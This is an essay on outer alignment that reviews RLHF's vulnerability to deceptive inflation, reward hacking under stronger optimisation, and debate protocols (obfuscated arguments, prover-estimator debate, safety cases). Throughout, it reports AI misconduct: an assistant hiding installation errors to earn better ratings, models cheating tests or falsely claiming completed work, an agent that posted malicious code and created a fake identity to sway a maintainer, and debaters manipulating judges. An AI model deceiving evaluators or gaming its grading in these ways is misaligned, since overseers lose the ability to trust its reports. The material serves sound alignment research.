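Some formal results bear directly on whether RLHF has a safe optimum. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier theorem with an encouraging conclusion. The theorem assumes that a person sees everything that happens and compares pairs of behaviors, and that the probability of the person preferring the better one rises with the difference in total reward (the return) according to a known formula.

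Under one version of the formula, someone who prefers A to B 88% of the time must value A about 2 units more. With unlimited comparisons, we can then infer every return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behavior is best. An agent that maximizes the learned return therefore does what the person wants.

The result changes when the person sees only part of what happens and has to guess the rest. The person then compares behaviors by how good they seem, so standard RLHF learns their apparent return, which is the true return plus any overestimate or minus any underestimate.

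Lang and colleagues prove a theorem about this case, assuming that what happens fully determines what the person sees. A policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of two faults when compared with a truly optimal policy that does not look best. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes the person overestimate it more, which raises its apparent return. In *overjustification*, it makes the person underestimate it less but lowers its true return.

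Suppose the best policy has a true return of 8 and an apparent return of 7, while the policy that RLHF selects has a true return of 5 and an apparent return of 9. The person underestimates the best policy by 1 and overestimates the selected policy by 4. A worse policy can look better only if the person's estimate of it is higher relative to its true return.

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the return is −5 for a visible failure, −6 for a hidden failure, and 0 for not attempting the installation. The person rating the assistant sees the same empty log after a hidden failure as after no attempt. If they think there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, they estimate its return at −0.6. After a failure, the assistant is therefore rated higher if it hides the error than if it shows it, even though the actual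 return is lower.

If the person puts the chance at 90%, they rate an empty log at −5.4, and the assistant no longer gains by hiding an error. But an assistant that sensibly skips a hopeless installation also gets −5.4. It would score better by trying, failing and showing the error, which wastes effort to make a good impression.

Developers could try to correct for what the person cannot see. Lang and colleagues show that even if developers know exactly what the person believes after every observation, the person's values can remain ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so developers can learn from feedback only the average value the person places on the two cases. A learned reward can fit this feedback perfectly even if it is much higher for suppression.

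In four test cases with a simulated human, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the human's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attribute one success to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the human's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

These failures occur even with unlimited feedback, so they are failures of the objective. Limited feedback adds another problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to large losses, because optimization favors answers the model overrates. Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers exactly right, the best of which is worth 9, but gives a worthless answer a score of 10. Its average error across the 1,000 answers is 0.01, yet an agent that maximizes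 the score picks the worthless answer and gets 0 instead of 9.

### What happens as optimization gets stronger

Optimizing a learned reward often helps at first and then does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a small mathematical model in which the score overrates some rare, poor outputs. As optimization toward the score gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.3085 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.398. With another method, which selects outputs by their scores, the true reward reaches about 0.68, then approaches 0.1 as the method settles on a bad output.

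According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a bounded true reward can change direction at most once under fairly general conditions. If developers could measure the true reward, they could stop optimizing at its peak. But they are usually optimizing a substitute because they can't measure the true reward.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model trained for legal reasoning. On 84 held-out cases, the model's surface signs of quality improved after training, but its accuracy fell. The share of responses in the required format dropped by 79 percentage points, which accounts for the entire loss of accuracy, and many responses ran on until they reached the length limit.

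On the few questions the model still answered, its accuracy rose by about 10 points, so it may not have lost any legal ability. Training also gamed the diagnostic score meant to catch this kind of failure. The reward here came from surface signals, and a human judge who relies on them could make the same mistake. But a judge who noticed that the model had stopped answering could easily correct it.

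Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with errors that reviewers don't notice. Suppose an AI's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers can recognize 90. If training on their feedback removes those 90, the research has improved a great deal, but the reviewers will find nothing wrong with it and may trust it more than they should. In most fields, later experiments would expose the remaining errors, but in alignment research the first sign of one might be the release of a dangerous system.

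The cited examples from 2026 are easier to detect. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misrepresent their work under pressure, but the stronger claim, about errors that reviewers cannot find, is inherently harder to test.

Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, gave a similar warning in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his argument that training rewards models for high scores instead of teaching them to really help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said systems already adjust their behavior to what an evaluator seems to be looking for.

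Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation. When a human maintainer obstructed the agent, it created a second identity to pose as a user and argue that the request was reasonable. The example shows an agent faking approval to get past a person, though it is not a direct case of gaming a reward, because the maintainer was not grading the agent.

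In an interview, Christiano said he expected that fixing exploits and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Does an objective have to be safe to maximize?

Alex Turner thinks the search for a rating that nobody can game is a mistake. In the essay that CHAI summarized, Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Rewards strengthen whatever computations in the network led to the rewarded behavior, and the resulting model may not pursue reward at all. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it treats for lifting its front paws. The treats help even though the trainer doesn't want the dog to lift its paws as often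 as possible.

Turner agrees that a model devoted to high ratings would be dangerous. He is 95% confident that any such rating can be fooled by inputs unrelated to what it was meant to measure. He concludes that developers should not build models that care about ratings. Developers who want diamonds, for example, should train an agent to care about diamonds, since it would have no reason to deceive the person counting them.

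Turner's main evidence comes from people. Human brains have reward circuitry, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximizing its output. Turner also cites a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an electrode and did so for whole days, neglecting her family and her health. Human reward circuitry would therefore fail Hubinger's criterion, yet it helped produce human values.

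Turner also argues that no reward computed in the physical world is safe to maximize, because an agent with enough control could tamper with the computer. Penalties may not prevent this. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step, while tampering loses 100 points once and then earns 10 per step. After 12 steps, tampering has the higher total. Since Hubinger counts ways of hacking a reward as part of its specification, every such reward would fail the outer alignment criterion for a sufficiently capable agent if Turner is right.

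The chisel view weakens Hubinger's Goodhart argument that flaws in an objective become more dangerous as models optimize it harder. In a discussion of the essay, Turner wrote that reward matters only in situations that come up in training. If the bridge model never produces the persuasive error, the error's high rating has no effect. But if the model produces it even occasionally, training strengthens whatever led to it, whether or not high ratings are the model's goal. With more extensive training, the model will try more answers and find more such errors, so developers still need ratings that are accurate for the answers it will reach in training.

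*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports Turner's view that the maximum of a reward is not all that matters. A reward can correctly rank the best output first and still hinder training if it gives a middling score to a bad output that the model is initially more likely to produce.

Hubinger has accepted part of the criticism. Turner quotes him as saying that the "biggest mistake" in the terminology was to presume that developers should find an aligned loss and then a model that optimizes it. Turner wrote an imaginary dialogue about an agent rewarded for reaching gold coins, and Hubinger called it a reasonable representation of his view. Hubinger's character grants that a reward the agent could fool is technically acceptable if training still produces an agent that cares about gold coins, but he expects that in practice developers will need better rewards to rule out agents that want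 silver coins or deceive their trainers.

Others questioned whether Turner's view makes alignment any easier. One commenter agreed that a loss does not directly determine a model's goals, but thought this gave developers even less control over the result. Another argued that if an agent hides a diamond from the evaluator and so receives the wrong reward, repeated errors of this kind could gradually change what the agent values. Turner replied that a more robust reward was not obviously the right fix. He regards predicting how rewards shape a model's values as the central unsolved problem, and says researchers cannot yet do it even for a scheme as simple as rewarding an AI whenever it makes someone smile.

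## Debate, in which models argue before a human judge

A model trained for approval can do well by fooling the person who rates it. Debate adds a second model, which is rewarded for exposing the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.

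The judge may only have to settle a small point. Suppose one debater, Alice, argues that the city should replace its bridge, citing a survey of the piers. The other, Bob, replies that the survey describes a different bridge. The judge can check this without understanding engineering.

In the version that Hubinger evaluates, a model called Alice trains by debating a copy of itself, and may defend any position. Each debater can cross-examine earlier copies of the other, inspect the other's internals, and show the judge any signs of deception. After training, developers can ask Alice for its position without running the debate.

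### Which position wins

A perfectly trained debater defends whatever position is most likely to win, so the objective is outer aligned only if honest, helpful positions win most often.

Suppose the city asks whether the bridge can carry heavy trucks. The honest answer would win 60% of debates and the best false answer 40%, so Alice answers honestly. The city then asks whether the bridge will last another 20 years. The honest answer needs a long argument and would win only 45% of debates, while a simple falsehood would win 55%. Alice gives the falsehood every time because it is more likely to win.

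As with learned rewards, a judge who is accurate on average can still reward false answers. Suppose a question has one true answer and nine false ones. The judge accepts the true answer 80% of the time and rejects eight of the false ones 95% of the time, but accepts the ninth 85% of the time. If Alice picked answers at random, the judge would be right in 85.5% of debates, but she always picks the ninth false answer because the judge accepts it most often.

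In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the judge must prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. An honest debater then wins most debates against a dishonest one, so honesty is the best policy for both. The condition fails if even one falsehood is persuasive enough to win half the time.

### Hubinger's objections and the attempts to fix the rules

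In a 2020 post on outer alignment, Hubinger objected that false claims can be easier to defend than true ones, because they offer fewer points to attack or are rhetorically stronger. The overview adds that more complicated arguments may be harder to defend even when they are true.

Hubinger's more fundamental objection was that nobody knows what optimal play in a debate looks like. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger said debate converges to something like what the judge would believe after hearing all the arguments. Those beliefs might be correct, or some arguments might be so persuasive that no rebuttal could undo their effect. Debate is harder to analyze than HCH because people would have to predict superhuman play.

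Barnes and colleagues tried to design debate rules that give honesty a systematic advantage. At OpenAI in 2019, they had people debate tricky physics questions. They wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart judges spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from their weak points.

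The new rules narrowed each round to one disputed claim. Hubinger had worried that attacking might be easier than defending, so each debater also had to present a case and criticize the other's.

Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguity. One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but this doesn't show that water will spill. If it includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

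Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, taken from the moment it made the claim, what "the iceberg" means. That copy has no information about which step is under attack. If it answers consistently, one of the steps is false under that meaning, and if its answers conflict, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found another problem with rewarding debaters for winning. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. An honest debater says so, while a dishonest one says 99.99%. In 98 of 100 such cases, the claim turns out true and the dishonest debater looks better.

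Their solution is to score the probabilities themselves. For example, a debater's score can be the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 points on the honest one in each of the 98 cases but loses 5.3 in each of the other two, a net loss of about 8.6. Hubinger's version rewards the probability of winning, so it would need a similar change.

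### What the NEXP result proves

Suppose Alice claims that a computation of about a million steps ends in a certain result. She must also state the computation's state at the halfway point. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob challenges that half. They repeat this with the challenged half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues showed that, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can use debate to answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial amount of time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

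The halving method fails if the halfway state is too long for the judge to read, because Alice can describe it vaguely. With cross-examination, Bob can ask an earlier copy of Alice for any single digit of the state, which forces Alice to commit to the whole state in advance. Barnes and colleagues showed that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, a class of problems in which the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially long.

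The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with an algorithm that always checks the last step correctly. Hubinger's overview lists the result under performance competitiveness. This makes sense because the theorem shows what debate could solve with a reliable judge, while outer alignment depends on whether real judges favor the truth.

For comparison, Hubinger writes that approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling can reach NP, a smaller class whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time. He adds that the difference may be minimal in practice, since no real model is arbitrarily strong.

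### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters with limited computing power cannot find every flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument that both debaters know is flawed, although neither can locate the flaw.

The standard example is RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime that nobody has publicly factored. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and splits the claim into two parts, that there are none below some number X and none above it. An honest debater can run a fast test showing that factors exist, but the test doesn't reveal where they are. Anyone who could reliably say which part was false could factor the number.

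Twenty such splits produce about a million ranges, at most two of which contain a factor. An honest debater who has to guess at each split will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

The judge can't just reject long arguments whose flaws nobody can find, because the dishonest debater can say that the proof behind the honest debater's test also contains an error somewhere. The judge will then see two long arguments in which every step checked looks right. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust this kind of argument, but for all the physics questions they were studying, they could build obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones.

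If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the set of conclusions a judge can trust shrinks to a class called MA. Roughly, these are the conclusions whose full arguments are short enough for the debaters to write out.

Taken literally, Hubinger's definition is unaffected by this problem, because it also covers debaters that can factor any number. But an objective that meets the definition could still reward lying when the debaters are limited to those that people can build.

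### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that doesn't require a debater to find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further.

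Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's new estimates differ from the old one, and she earns it only if she names the direction correctly. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw.

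Bob can't win by doubting everything either. If Alice knows a subclaim is true and Bob calls it unlikely, Alice can keep debating it until Bob raises the estimate or the human rules against Bob. Rewards grow each round, so Alice's final gain outweighs any earlier losses.

An honest Alice can win, assuming she can answer every subquestion correctly and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

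For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of error, the chance that the majority is overturned is at most 4%. But in a proof whose 100 steps must all hold, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make it certain that one of them is wrong.

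Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, finding one flaw by random search takes about 100,000 debates. If ρ is 4, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal.

If the only arguments for a true conclusion are unstable, the protocol rejects the conclusion, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Even without stability, Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from winning without using much more computation than she does, provided each round has few subclaims. An early preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 revision corrects the error.

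If both assumptions hold often enough, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at any approximate equilibrium in which Bob responds to Alice's strategy, where ε is now a chosen error level. If ε is 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time. The theorem still assumes that human judgment is correct, and it does not show that the remaining errors are benign.

### The safety case and its outer alignment premise

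A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Most of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute.

The argument consists of the claims that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, that in any such equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, that the error rate stays low during deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

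The claim about mistakes at equilibrium is the outer alignment premise because it concerns what the game rewards, not whether training succeeds. To support it, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a process far too large to run, in which debaters produce every possible argument and counterargument and simulated human judges assess every path. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that those answers are mostly true.

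I think the full tree partly answers Hubinger's objection that nobody can describe optimal debate, because it gives debate an optimum that people can reason about, much as HCH does for imitative amplification.

But the case for debate has several gaps. Some truths, such as a researcher's sense of which experiments are promising, may be hard to defend step by step. Prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination, so a false argument might succeed by using a word differently in different subclaims. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but their systematic biases won't, and Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. They also leave the evidence for stability blank.

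In an online version of the paper, Hilton and colleagues (2025) say that debate would solve outer alignment if combined with good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that the models explore good strategies in training. They do not think anyone can make a strong alignment argument from the sketch yet. In Hubinger's terms, the exploration guarantees concern whether training reaches the optimum, so they fall outside the outer alignment test.

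### What experiments have found

Before 2025, debate had mostly helped judges when the debaters could see information that the judge could not. Buhl and colleagues note that this benefit had not extended to settings where the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gains in judge accuracy from training models to debate.

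The more recent experiments below test language models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly with another model as judge. They therefore provide little evidence about human biases.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a model argues its case without an opponent. On code, logic and math, debate did better only when the judge's ability was above a certain threshold. Judges above it included Claude Opus 4.5, with Opus 4.6 debating, and Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini 3.1 Pro debating. Nobody knows whether humans would be above the corresponding threshold for superhuman debaters.

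Researchers can also imitate training with little compute by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that scores best. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, choosing the best of ten raised accuracy by 20–40%. The debaters were Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the tasks covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Where optimization caused overfitting to the judge, more rounds of debate reduced it.

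*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* found no clear benefit from self-play. Optimizing only the model that proposed answers worked about as well as optimizing both it and its critic. A fixed critic may be enough at this level of optimization, but a perfectly optimized proposer would find any falsehood that a fixed critic missed.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning, using reasoning tasks involving long texts. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still reported misaligned incentives.

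Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind had better results on competition math in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Alice proposed a solution, Bob criticized it, and a language model judged whether it was correct. When Alice trained without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With Bob, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without Bob and the peak from training on the correct answers.

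Bob also learned to manipulate the judge, writing in capitals and insisting that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The researchers limited the length of Bob's visible criticism because accuracy collapsed without a limit in preliminary runs. They accept that Bob may lie, since they deploy only Alice's first answer. That safeguard is less reassuring in Hubinger's version, where the same model plays both parts and so also practices defending falsehoods.

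Smaller training runs from July 2026, in which a Qwen model debated before a weaker Llama judge, had a similar problem. In the longer debates, the critic learned to agree with a solution before attacking it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. Even a harsh judge can reward honesty. If correct answers win 20% of the time and wrong ones 5%, for example, the proposer still does best by answering correctly.
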